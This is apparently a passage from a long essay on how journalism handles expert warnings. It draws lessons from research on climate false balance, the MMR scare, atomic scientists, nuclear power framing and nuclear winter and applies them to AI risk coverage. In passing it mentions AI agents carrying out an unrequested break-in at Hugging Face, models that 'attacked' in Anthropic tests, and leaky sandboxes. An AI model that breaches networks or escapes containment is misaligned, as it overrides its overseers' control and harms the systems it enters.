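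Boykoff and Boykoff also argued that balanced coverage had skewed public understanding and helped the US government delay action. They inferred this from counts of articles and did not measure what readers believed. Inkstain's post *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cited surveys in which Americans already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate.

### Contrarians in the news, and how to count them

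*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) also looked for false balance, by comparing media coverage of 386 prominent contrarians, people who publicly dispute the consensus on climate change, with coverage of the 386 most cited climate scientists. It counted how many of about 100,000 English-language articles on climate change featured someone from each group.

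The researchers repeated the count for 30 mainstream outlets, and again for academics only. Just 224 of the contrarians had published a paper in the research database, so in the academics-only count they compared these 224 with the 224 most cited scientists.

| People and outlets | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 386, all outlets | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians, by 49% |
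| All 386, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians, by 1% |
| 224 published, all outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians, by 5% |
| 224 published, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists, by 38% |

The 49% lead is the least informative of these results because the two groups were chosen differently. Petersen and colleagues drew their contrarians from keynote speakers at a sceptics' conference, lead authors on a sceptical rival to the IPCC's reports, and people profiled on a website that accuses them of spreading climate disinformation. These people are known for their public opposition, so they would probably get more publicity than the scientists, who were chosen for their journal citations.

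The contrarians also included politicians. UC Merced's *Media Creates False Balance on Climate Science, Study Shows* names Senator James Inhofe and Rex Tillerson, a former US secretary of state. Newspapers cover a secretary of state regardless of his views on climate science. An article that quotes a contrarian only to refute him also counts toward the contrarians' total. Counts of names in AI news have the same weakness.

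Comparing only published academics in mainstream outlets avoids some of these problems, and in that comparison the scientists appeared in 1.4 times as many articles as the contrarians. Petersen and colleagues still find the result troubling, because the same scientists had 7.6 times as many citations. Citations are a better guide to expertise here than in AI news, since the climate dispute was about a scientific finding and the citations were for research on it.

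False balance in the narrower sense seems to have declined a great deal. *Beyond false balance* (Brüggemann and Engesser, 2017) cites a follow-up by Maxwell Boykoff in which the share of US newspaper articles with balanced coverage fell from more than a third in 2003 to about 3% in 2006. But other researchers still found contrarians in a fifth of British press articles on climate between 2007 and 2011, and in almost a third of articles in a study of the US press.

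To study how journalists used quotes from climate contrarians, Brüggemann and Engesser analysed 936 articles from 2011 and 2012 in five countries and surveyed the journalists who had written them. Reporters still quoted contrarians, but usually told readers that the contrarians were wrong. Brüggemann and Engesser call this interpretive journalism. They have some reservations about it, because it kept attention on a contest between “warners” and “deniers” and away from more important debates about climate change.

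*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), the longest recent count, covers 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from 2005 to 2019. Of 4,856 sampled articles, 2,662 mentioned the causes of climate change. Of these, 90% represented the science accurately, 150 (5.6%) gave false balance, and 113 (4.2%) played down or denied the human contribution. Accuracy was significantly lower in three conservative newspapers and their Sunday editions: Canada's *National Post*, Australia's *Daily Telegraph* and Britain's *Daily Mail*.

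McAllister and colleagues included letters and opinion pieces, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable with those from 2004, but the difference is too large for that to explain much of it. The researchers also complain that scholars still cite the 2004 study as evidence of a current problem. Anyone who uses climate reporting as a warning to AI journalists should add that climate journalists mostly corrected their false balance.

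### Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

In 1998, Andrew Wakefield of the Royal Free Hospital in London and his colleagues published a *Lancet* study of 12 children with an unusual bowel syndrome. It suggested a link between the measles virus and autism or bowel disease. At a press conference, Wakefield proposed replacing the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) with three separate injections at yearly intervals. None of his 12 co-authors endorsed this. Much larger studies then found no link between the vaccine and autism, and the *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

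At first, science and health journalists handled most of the coverage and kept the claim in proportion, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The scare gained momentum from 2001, partly because Prime Minister Tony Blair refused to say whether his baby son Leo had received the vaccine. In February 2002, a BBC documentary about Wakefield's case and an outbreak of measles put MMR at the top of the news.

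Lewis and Speers, in *Misleading media reporting?*, analysed 561 British television, radio and newspaper reports from 28 January to 15 September 2002. Of these, 69% mentioned the possible link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but only 37% mentioned evidence that the vaccine was safe. Separate vaccines came up in 58%, though nobody had tested them as an alternative. Journalists often put the two sides in one sentence, as when ITV News said that ministers insisted on the jab, “which some doctors have linked to autism”.

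Only a quarter of the reports mentioned Wakefield, even though he was the lone expert at the center of the story. In *Journalists and jabs*, a second article on the same coverage, Speers and Lewis found his name in half the MMR articles in the *Sunday Times* and the *Observer*, but in only 12% of those in the *Sun* and the *Mirror*. The tabloids usually attributed his claim to "some research" without naming him.

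This complicates the idea that famous messengers are the problem with science news. A reader who knew that the claim came mainly from one man, and that his co-authors had not backed his advice, would have had good reason to doubt it. By leaving out his name, newspapers made a weak source look like a body of research. Something similar happened on a small scale when Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction reappeared as Hinton's. When journalists separate a claim from the person who first made it, readers can't tell whether two reports of it reflect two people's opinions or one person's opinion repeated.

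Nearly all medical experts supported the MMR vaccine, so journalists often turned to parents for the opposing view. Of the parents they quoted, 67% opposed the vaccine and 13% supported it, although about 84% of children were receiving it at the time. Scientists had to answer worried mothers with statistics. Science and medical correspondents produced only 20% of the stories.

Lewis and Speers also commissioned two surveys of more than 1,000 people each, in April and October 2002. In April, 39% thought there was equal evidence on both sides of the debate about MMR and autism. By October, that share had risen to 53%, and only 23% knew that the weight of evidence was against a link.

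The surveys can't show that balanced reporting caused the whole misunderstanding. None was done before the February coverage, and the belief that both sides had equal evidence became more common after most of the coverage was over. Lewis and Speers think people remember the broad outline of a story and work out the rest from it. Someone who remembers an argument about MMR, but none of the details, may well assume that both sides had evidence. Some reports did set “the vast array of medical experts” against Wakefield, but people don't seem to have remembered that.

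In the April survey, 41% of those who would choose MMR knew that the evidence pointed to no link, compared with 20% of those who preferred separate injections. Misinformed people may have avoided the vaccine, or people who distrusted it may have dismissed the evidence. Vaccination rates fell from a high of 92% to below 80% in early 2003, although the decline had begun in 1998.

Some coverage of the MMR vaccine made no attempt at balance. The *Sun* and the *Daily Mail* campaigned for separate vaccines. Spiked's *Anti-MMR mania* (2008) describes research by Tammy Boyce, who found many "over-balanced" stories that made the evidence on each side look equal, but also "under-balanced" ones by partisan journalists. A rule against false balance would not have prevented the under-balanced stories.

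### What two opposing experts do to readers

Experiments can establish that news coverage changes readers' beliefs, which surveys can't, because the researcher decides who reads what. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. Three were about a possible link between vaccines and autism, presenting claims for and against it, only the claims for it, or only the claims against it. The fourth was about something else. Readers of the article presenting both sides were less certain that vaccines did not cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided.

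The same pair reported an almost identical design with 320 undergraduates in *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013). Readers of the balanced article were also less inclined to vaccinate any children they might have. The two reports are too similar to count safely as independent confirmations, and the question about children was hypothetical for most of the undergraduates.

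A balanced article differs from a one-sided one in many ways, and its readers have no other information about what experts think. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) therefore used a stricter test. Koehler told all participants exactly how the experts were divided, then showed some of them two opposing comments. The comments gave no new information about how many experts were on each side, so they shouldn't have changed anyone's estimate of agreement.

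The experts in his main experiment were a panel of economists at leading American universities. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements, with the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read a comment from an economist who agreed and another from one who disagreed. The last column of the table is calculated from Koehler's percentages and gives the chance that a reporter who picked two of these economists at random would get one who agreed and one who disagreed.

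| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car fuel standards | 93% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 19% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 27% |

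The chance that two randomly chosen economists take opposite sides is 2 × (share who agree) × (share who disagree). For the carbon tax, this is 2 × 0.93 × 0.02, or about 1 in 27. For the minimum wage, it is more than 1 in 4. A journalist who always quotes one economist from each side of the carbon tax question therefore shows readers a split that random choice would rarely produce.

The paired comments made participants think experts agreed less on the carbon tax and taxi fares, where agreement was in fact strong. Participants who had read the comments were also less likely to think experts agreed enough on these two issues to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to how much agreement participants saw on automation and the minimum wage, where experts were divided.

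Koehler describes the drop in perceived agreement on those two issues as quite large. But the pattern was not statistically clear when he asked people to predict how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement. Participants may have used the percentages for questions that called for a number but relied on the quarrel for their general impression.

Koehler had found a similar pattern with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked, disliked or had mixed feelings about each of ten films, and some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. Those who read the excerpts were worse at telling well-reviewed films from mediocre ones. The effect was larger when participants had to rate each excerpt, which suggests that it depends on how closely people read them. A television debate might therefore distort people's judgment more than two sentences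 on a screen do, but Koehler did not test this.

False balance can mislead readers, but it doesn't do so in every experiment. Koehler cites one by Corbett and Durfee in which adding a dissenting scientist to a news story had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed, while adding contrary research findings did. In another, by Jensen and Hurley, conflicting news stories made one scientific issue seem more uncertain and another less so.

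The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a journalist may quote both sides but also tells readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. The BBC and NPR have adopted versions of it. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which telling people the expert consensus led them to give climate deniers less weight. In other experiments that Koehler reviews, such information also reduced the distortion caused by false balance. However, vaguely describing a position as a minority view did not remove the distortion entirely, and Koehler's participants were misled even when they saw exact percentages.

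In a vaccine experiment by Dixon and others that Koehler describes, figures on expert agreement worked better alongside a photograph of one or more scientists who represented the majority. Faces attract more attention than percentages. A newspaper that illustrates every AI story with Hinton could use this effect by picturing a range of researchers, with a line on what each thinks.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

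Koehler left open whether his results apply to other subjects, and none of the studies above tested AI news. The comparison therefore depends on how similar the situations are, and they differ in several important ways.

One difference between climate change and AI risk is how much experts agree. McAllister and colleagues cite studies in which 97% of relevant scientists accept that people contribute to climate change, whereas surveys show that AI researchers are much more divided about catastrophe. Quoting LeCun beside Hinton is therefore not like quoting Corbyn beside the IPCC. If Koehler's result for divided issues carries over, the pairing should do little to distort readers' sense of how much experts agree, because there is less agreement to hide. The research on false balance thus gives little reason to leave LeCun out. An article that presents only Hinton's view of extinction is closer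 to the under-balanced MMR stories, at least in giving readers one side of an ongoing dispute.

Even when a field is divided, two opposing quotes can misrepresent it. In one version of the film experiment, participants who read two typical reviews rated the critics' overall agreement at about 4.5, against 3.6 for those who saw only the numbers and 2.5 for those who read two extreme reviews. Koehler suggests that opposing comments may make people imagine two camps of about equal size. More than a third of the economists were uncertain about automation and wages, but neither of the quoted comments came from them. A reporter quoting Hinton and LeCun could also quote a researcher who is unsure, or include a survey result that shows the spread of opinion.

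Climate scientists and vaccine researchers had data on the question in dispute, such as temperature records and studies of vaccinated children, that could show who was right. Nobody has data on human extinction by AI, so journalists can't report the weight of evidence on it in the same sense. They can only report how opinion is distributed and what reasons people give. Agreement among forecasters would also be weaker evidence than agreement about measurements, because the forecasters could all share the same mistaken assumption.

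But there is data on some parts of AI risk. Investigators can establish what OpenAI's agents did inside Hugging Face's network, and Anthropic could rerun the tests on its models and count how often the models attacked. A story should report findings like these plainly, and giving equal space to someone who merely doubts them would be false balance. Whether such behaviour leads to extinction is a forecast, and whether governments should ban superintelligence is a political choice, so stories about either should include several views. Inkstain's complaint about the climate study is useful here, because a journalist who treats the findings, the forecast and the political choice as one debate will either cast doubt on facts or present a forecast as settled.

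Credentials are less helpful here than they were with climate. Brüggemann and Engesser note that few contrarians were climate scientists, and a reporter could find out in minutes that many had never published on the subject. A reporter can't use that check to choose between Hinton and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for the same line of research. Checking credentials is more useful when Hinton's opponent is Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips. Even then, readers learn about Huang's interests but not whether his criticism of Hinton's number is correct.

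Climate contrarians denied a real danger, while Wakefield warned of one that did not exist. Hinton and Bengio are also warning of a danger, so their critics might compare them to Wakefield. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because many researchers share their concern, while Wakefield's own co-authors did not support his proposal. A closer precedent may be James Hansen, the NASA scientist who told the US Congress in 1988 that human activity was warming the planet. He spoke two years before the IPCC published its first assessment, and later research supported him.

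Hansen was right and Wakefield was wrong, but both had scientific posts, a frightening message and a great deal of press attention. The difference between them showed in work that other people could check. Speers and Lewis judged that the MMR reporters' worst failure was questioning the vaccine's defenders hard while hardly examining the case against it. An AI reporter can avoid this by asking Hinton what he bases his 10% on, and asking LeCun with equal persistence why he expects engineers to keep building good enough sandboxes.

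Some of the harm that false balance did in those fields has no direct equivalent in AI. A parent who misunderstood the evidence on MMR could decide against vaccination, and the child could catch measles. Few readers of a story about superintelligence face a comparable decision, so the finding about vaccination intentions doesn't transfer. Koehler's finding about policy is more relevant, because people who overestimate disagreement among experts may conclude that governments should wait until the experts have settled it.

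This makes coverage that pits warners against deniers a worrying model for AI news, although the deniers in the AI debate are serious scientists. Euronews has already sorted the people in that debate into "doomers" and "boosters". Hinton and LeCun disagree about extinction, but LeCun's criticism of the leaky sandbox gives readers who trust him as good a reason to want outside checks on containment as anything Hinton says. An article organized around their disagreement could easily leave that out.

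## What nuclear reporting shows about scientists who warn of their own work

Hinton and Bengio warn about a technology they helped to create. James Hansen, who warned about global warming, and Andrew Wakefield, who claimed the MMR vaccine was dangerous, had no such role in what they spoke against. The closest precedent is the group of physicists who built the atomic bomb and then spent two years telling Americans to be afraid of it.

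### Fear as a method

In the autumn of 1945, scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, began campaigning for civilian control of atomic research in the United States and international control of atomic weapons. Most were young researchers, according to *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004). Only six of the 23 delegates at their Washington office that November were 35 or older. The government already listened to project leaders such as J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who stayed out of the movement.

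Magazines featured more famous scientists because the movement hired a writer, Michael Amrine, and placed articles under prominent scientists' names. The most famous was Albert Einstein, who from 1946 chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for the movement. Einstein could attract donations and attention, but he had not worked on the bomb. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had helped build it and had seen the ruins of Hiroshima, was a better source on its effects. At the 2026 Senate briefing, Cotra had a similar advantage over Hinton.

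The scientists used fear deliberately. Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, quotes the office manager of the Chicago group telling a speaker to “Scare them a little” and, incidentally, to provide some scientific background. The chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, began an article in *Collier's* with “I write this to frighten you”. Editors willingly helped. *Life* illustrated an imaginary atomic war with a drawing of Manhattan in rubble. In 1947 *Reader's Digest* described an imaginary radioactive mist over New York and put the dead and missing at 389,101, an exact figure that made the story read like a news report.

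Oppenheimer also thought it useless to “rub the edges off this new terror”, as Smithsonian magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) recounts. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr disagreed and wanted more emphasis on cooperation. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that Americans had heard almost nothing but horror stories for two years. Boyer points out that Lilienthal had tactical reasons for preferring a cheerful message.

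The campaign also taught the public a good deal. Its book *One World or None* (1946) sold nearly 100,000 copies. In it, the physicist Eugene Wigner explained chain reactions by comparing them with burning coal. Two other contributors, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, estimated that another industrial country could build a bomb within six years. By Drueding's account, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was saying it would take 60 years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, sooner than either estimate, but the physicists were far closer. They were well placed to make this forecast because they knew how hard each step had been.

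The atomic scientists were less convincing on politics. One leaflet reduced their message to three points: there can be no secret, there can be no defence, and there must be world control. The first two are judgments about science and engineering, but the third is a political conclusion that doesn't follow from them. The last chapter of *One World or None* told readers to keep informed and write to Congress but gave them no plan to support. The commentator Elmer Davis found the contributors persuasive in their own field but thought few scientists had mastered political thinking. Marcus now says much the same of AI researchers on television.

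The scientists' frightening warnings also gave people a standard for judging the next explosion. In July 1946 the United States tested an atomic bomb on a fleet of 73 ships at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The blast sank two immediately, and press coverage implied that the scientists had exaggerated. Reports over the following days described worse damage, but Drueding writes that the first impression lasted.

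### What the campaign achieved

The standard history of the movement is *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) by Alice Kimball Smith. According to an essay on Portside, Smith used archives and interviews to show that scientists in Chicago had settled on definite aims during the war. They wanted to give Japan a preview of the bomb's power and a chance to surrender, to free science from official secrecy, and to prevent an arms race through international institutions. Smith was close to her subject, having lived at Los Alamos and later worked as an assistant editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the movement's magazine, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

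Drueding, who relies heavily on Smith, credits the movement with helping to defeat a bill in Congress that would have put atomic research under military control, and then helping to pass the 1946 act that created a civilian commission. The movement failed to secure international control. A negotiator the scientists distrusted took the American proposal to the United Nations, the Soviet Union rejected its terms, and the talks ended in deadlock in 1948.

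Boyer judges the campaign more harshly. He says the 1946 act gave the appearance of civilian control and the campaign otherwise achieved practically nothing. He also thinks it backfired. Americans who had learned to dread the bomb concluded that they would be safest with more and bigger ones, and when President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly supported him. Boyer's strongest evidence comes from Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin* and had taken part in the campaign. Rabinowitch wrote in 1951 that it had left people “half-educated”, aware of how terrible the weapon was but not that diplomacy was the best way to escape it.

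The second half of this argument is much weaker than the first. Truman made his decision a few months after the Soviet test, and the Soviet Union would presumably have built its bomb whatever *Collier's* printed. Boyer lists Soviet policy and anti-communist feeling among the causes of the movement's collapse. He also admits that childhood memories of sermons about hell may have made him suspicious of persuasion by terror. The historian Jessica Wang explains the collapse differently. According to *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a Physics World review of her book, the scientists succeeded while they organized in public and lost their influence after they retreated to negotiating in private. If she is right, their mistake was to stop talking to the public, which is almost the opposite of Boyer's lesson.

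Both explanations are compatible with Rabinowitch's complaint. The campaign drew attention, and its readers could learn roughly how a bomb worked, but it failed to persuade people to support a remedy that matched the danger they feared.

### Seven ways to see a reactor

In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, a history of how American journalists had framed the civilian nuclear industry since 1945. They analysed television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns, concentrating on events that had prompted a burst of commentary. They sorted the coverage into seven “packages”, each with a central frame and associated metaphors and catchphrases.

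| Package | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Progress | Nuclear power is the next step in technical and economic development |
| Energy independence | Reactors at home free the country from foreign oil |
| Devil's bargain | Plentiful power now, with a terrible price later |
| Runaway | People have released a force they can't control |
| Public accountability | The companies that profit from reactors answer to nobody |
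| Not cost-effective | Nuclear power is a bad investment |
| Soft paths | Society should choose smaller, gentler sources of energy and waste less |

A package frames an issue without committing people to a position for or against it. People who share the progress frame can still disagree about where to build a reactor, and the devil's bargain frame suits people who are ambivalent about nuclear power.

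Until the late 1960s, almost all news coverage of nuclear power used the progress frame. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in October 1966, journalists gave it little coverage because they had no other established frame that fit a reactor accident. By the time of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, environmental and consumer groups had spent years offering alternatives, and public accountability and runaway became the main frames. *Time* put the plant on its cover with the words “Nuclear Nightmare”, and a passage quoted in Big Think's *Going Nuclear* says reporters went on to find construction flaws and bad management at plants across the country. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster strengthened the same two frames, although defenders of the American industry could answer that the Soviet reactor had lacked a proper containment building.

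The physical events don't explain the difference between Detroit and Pennsylvania. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, and an independent review found no convincing evidence of extra cancers in the area over the next six years, as the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Gamson and Modigliani explain a package's success by how well it fits wider cultural themes, who promotes it, and whether it suits the way journalists work. The runaway package fit the familiar stories of Frankenstein and the genie in the bottle. Headlines that call an AI agent "rogue" draw on the same stories. When Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the July breach, he was using something close to the public accountability package.

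The choice between those two frames matters for policy. The public accountability frame identifies someone who could have acted differently and whom a regulator could inspect. The runaway frame tends to encourage resignation, because a regulator could do little if control were already lost.

Gamson and Modigliani treated news and public opinion as two parallel systems in which people make sense of an issue, and didn't claim that one simply drives the other. People also use their own experience and what they hear from friends. Polls support this view. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* cites Harris polls in which supporters of nuclear power first outnumbered opponents by three to one, but by only two to one in October 1978, so support was falling before the accident. It recovered somewhat after the burst of publicity about the accident ended, even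 though the theme of progress had not regained its old place in the news. People were also more willing to approve of nuclear power in general than of a plant in their own town.

Gamson and Modigliani argue that the history of the packages helps explain these patterns, but they had no record of what any individual had read. A writer quoted by the Los Angeles Times held that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the volume of reporting, whatever its content. This simpler theory would also explain the recovery. If it is right, even a calm and accurate series of articles about AI agents would increase opposition to the agents while the series ran.

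### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

On 30 October 1983, the Sunday supplement *Parade* carried a cover story by Carl Sagan warning that smoke from burning cities could bring on a "nuclear winter". It reached more than 10 million people, three weeks before the television film *The Day After* depicted a nuclear war. The next day Sagan repeated the warning to scientists and reporters in Washington. Fellman recalls in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* that Sagan told them he wished it were only a ghost story for Halloween. The full scientific paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article.

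Soot high in the air absorbs incoming sunlight but lets much of the ground's heat escape into space, so the surface cools. The paper's five authors calculated that temperatures might fall by 15 to 25°C. Sagan had contributed little of the science, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, but his fame was useful. Three of his co-authors worked at a NASA laboratory whose director feared antagonizing the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded the director to drop his objections. The public might have heard much less about the work without a celebrity among its authors.

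The social scientist Brian Martin compares Sagan's 1983 warning with one from the mid-1970s, when scientists said that nuclear war could destroy much of the ozone layer. The press paid comparatively little attention to the earlier warning. Those scientists didn't run a large media operation, but the peace movement was also weak then and very strong by 1983, so the comparison can't separate Sagan's effect from the movement's.

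Publishing in *Parade* first meant that millions of people heard the conclusion before most scientists could examine the assumptions. Martin lists several assumptions that pushed the results towards the worst case. The model had only one dimension, height, so it couldn't represent the warming influence of oceans on nearby land. The paper acknowledged this in its text, but its summary and tables stressed the extreme results for land. It also reported that a war using only 100 megatons could bring on a nuclear winter. Many readers took this to mean any war of that size, but the calculation assumed 1,000 bombs and a vast number of burning cities.

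The climate scientist Alan Robock recalled on Science Friday that two Soviet researchers had made the same calculation and found that so much smoke would make the surface cold and dark. This independent result supports the step from smoke to cold, but not the estimate of how much smoke a war would produce. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had worked on the problem early, later concluded that "nuclear autumn" was a better name for the likely effect, but they denied that this eliminated the basic danger.

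Sagan (1983) also argued in *Nuclear Winter* that the superpowers owned far more weapons than they needed to deter an attack, because the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more. This argument did not depend on a climate model, so a reader could accept it and doubt the predicted temperatures, or the reverse. That became harder once the public associated both claims with Sagan himself.

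US officials listened to Sagan but did not do what he asked. At a hearing in March 1985, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear war might wreck the climate but saw no reason to reconsider its strategy. Sagan said he would give the Pentagon's report a D, or perhaps a C minus. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, replied that he “didn't hear a word of science” from Sagan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*. Martin found that most governments interpreted the theory to suit their existing policies. The Australian government, for instance, argued that removing American bases would gain the country nothing because nuclear winter would reach everyone.

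NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* gives Sagan more credit, saying he changed the debate about whether anyone could win a nuclear war. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev mentioned Sagan's influence when he met Reagan in 1988, but compliments between governments are weak evidence of what influenced either government.

Some scientists resented Sagan's use of fame for advocacy, and opponents found it easier to attack him than the calculations. The American Physical Society still honoured the work, giving the team and two earlier researchers an award for physics in the public interest. The most lasting reaction came from a few physicists and astronomers who supported Reagan's missile-defence plan. In 1984 they founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed news outlets to "balance" critical stories about the plan. It later did the same with climate change, so the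 fight over nuclear winter contributed to the false balance in climate news.

### Bombs, reactors and intent

News about nuclear dangers has often conflated deliberate bombings with accidental reactor meltdowns. The historian Spencer Weart traces much of the dread of nuclear power to fear of bombs and fallout, as Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* explains. Physics World describes his view that passions unrelated to the technology tend to derail public discussion of it.

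The deliberate use of nuclear weapons resembles AI misuse, and reactor accidents resemble misalignment. In both fields, the two dangers need different remedies. Arms treaties address the use of weapons, while operator training and better containment buildings address reactor accidents.

Treating bombs and reactors as separate subjects could also mislead people. In the 1950s, the contrast between the peaceful atom and the military one made reactors look safe by comparison and hid the fact that plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. The 1946 plan for international control relied partly on "denaturing" such material by adding contaminants to make it useless in weapons, but many scientists suspected that a determined country could reverse the process.

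A nuclear accident is a poor comparison for AI misalignment because a melting reactor isn't working towards anything. It resembles a buggy program more than a misaligned one. A journalist can also clear up confusion about a nuclear story by saying whether it is about a bomb or a power station. But the same AI model may be used in a crime and may also carry out a break-in nobody requested, so the journalist has to find out what people told it to do. These differences are another reason to be wary of Hinton's comparison with Chernobyl.

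### After Hiroshima and before

The atomic scientists warned of a weapon that had already destroyed two cities, whereas Hinton and Bengio warn partly of systems that nobody has built. This is the most serious objection to comparing the two groups, and it is mostly right. In 1946 no informed person doubted that an atomic bomb could kill 100,000 people, while informed people do doubt that AI could kill everyone.

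Hiroshima proved only part of what the physicists were saying. They also correctly predicted an arms race, but the second nuclear war that many of them feared hasn't happened in more than 80 years. Today's researchers are in a similar position, though their demonstration, the breach of Hugging Face, was smaller.

Nuclear winter is a closer match for human extinction by AI, since nobody could observe either without suffering it. But Sagan and his co-authors estimated how much smoke a given number of bombs would produce and how far temperatures would fall as a result. Other scientists could check and correct each step, and some concluded that the effect would be a milder "nuclear autumn". Hinton's 10% figure is not based on a similar series of estimates.

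*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the 1979 accident to argue that people who want to influence policy after a visible AI accident should shape the media environment beforehand, perhaps with realistic fiction. The contrast between Detroit and Three Mile Island supports acting beforehand, since the frames already available affected how people understood an accident. Using fiction looks riskier after Bikini, where a frightening picture made a real explosion seem tame.

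John Mecklin edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists alarmed at their own invention, and now has to decide how it should cover AI. He had earlier said that the magazine covers “the most important things first and most strongly”, because without a civilization the other issues won't matter. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), Mecklin discussed the statement on extinction that AI researchers and executives had just signed. He thought such warnings were useful if they led governments to start managing the technology. He added that experts differ a good deal over whether and when machine superintelligence will arrive.

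His rule works well for nuclear weapons, which everyone agrees could end a civilization. Experts disagree about whether AI could. CJR suggested that this debate at least makes AI an existential question, but a debate can justify coverage without justifying top placement.

The atomic campaign's worst result could recur with AI. Someone who fears a rival's bomb has a reason, good or bad, to want a larger arsenal at home, and someone who fears that China will misuse AI has a similar reason to want American companies to hurry. Misalignment gives no such reason, because if nobody knows how to control a system, building it first only means that the accident happens at home. A reader who has learned from the news that AI is terrifying, but not why, could easily support the race that Hinton wants to slow.

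## Experiments on the messenger: whether a famous or expert source changes minds

History can't show how much Carl Sagan's name added to the alarm over nuclear winter, because nobody gave a comparable group of Americans the same warning from an unknown physicist. Experiments can make that kind of comparison. Researchers write one message, credit it to different speakers, and let chance decide which version each participant reads. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in age, politics and knowledge of the subject. Any difference between their answers, beyond what luck would produce, is then due to the speaker:

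effect of the source = average answer with speaker A − average answer with speaker B

The meaning of the result depends on how sources A and B differ. If A is Hinton and B is an anonymous blogger, the result reflects the combined effect of expertise, fame, a Nobel Prize and perhaps a trustworthy face. To measure the effect of fame alone, researchers need B to be someone as expert as Hinton whom readers have never heard of.

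### Nonsense from a physicist

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, tested 10,195 people in 24 countries. Each participant read two statements from the New Age Bullshit Generator, a website that combines spiritual buzzwords into grammatical but meaningless sentences. One statement was credited to a fictional authority on particle physics and the other to a fictional spiritual authority. The physicist wore an old-fashioned suit and appeared in front of a blackboard of equations, while the guru wore robes and appeared in front of a purple galaxy. The researchers swapped the statements between the two men so that neither was always credited with the more convincing one.

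Participants rated each statement's credibility from 1 to 7. The physicist's nonsense scored 0.70 points higher than the guru's on average, and higher in every country. About 76% of people rated the physicist's at or above the middle of the scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. Religious people also rated the physicist's higher, but by a smaller margin. Hoogeveen and colleagues originally predicted no overall difference because they expected religious people to prefer the guru.

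The researchers don't think gullibility fully explains the result. The typical rating was the exact midpoint, which many people may have chosen because they couldn't judge the claim. It is also sensible to trust an expert on a claim one can't evaluate, since scientists have often been right about things that sound absurd, such as giving people a virus to prevent disease. Participants spent slightly longer on the physicist's statement (a median of 28.3 seconds, against 27.0) but were no better at recognizing its words afterwards.

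The 0.70-point gap is between a physicist and a guru. Nobody read the nonsense without a speaker, so part of the gap could be due to distrust of gurus. The name, clothes, backdrop and profession also changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Fame probably contributed very little, since only one participant mentioned recognizing the photographs, which were of the physicist Enrico Fermi and the spiritual writer José Argüelles. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite another study that comes closer to testing fame, in which people found nonsense more profound when it was attributed to Aristotle or the Dalai Lama than when it had no author.

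Most readers can't check Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction any better than they could check the physicist's gibberish, even though the estimate isn't nonsense. But they can follow his story about an AI that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and decides to get rid of people, and look for holes in it. If people rely on the source mainly when they can't judge the content, Hinton's name should matter more for the estimate than for the story.

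### What advocacy costs a scientist

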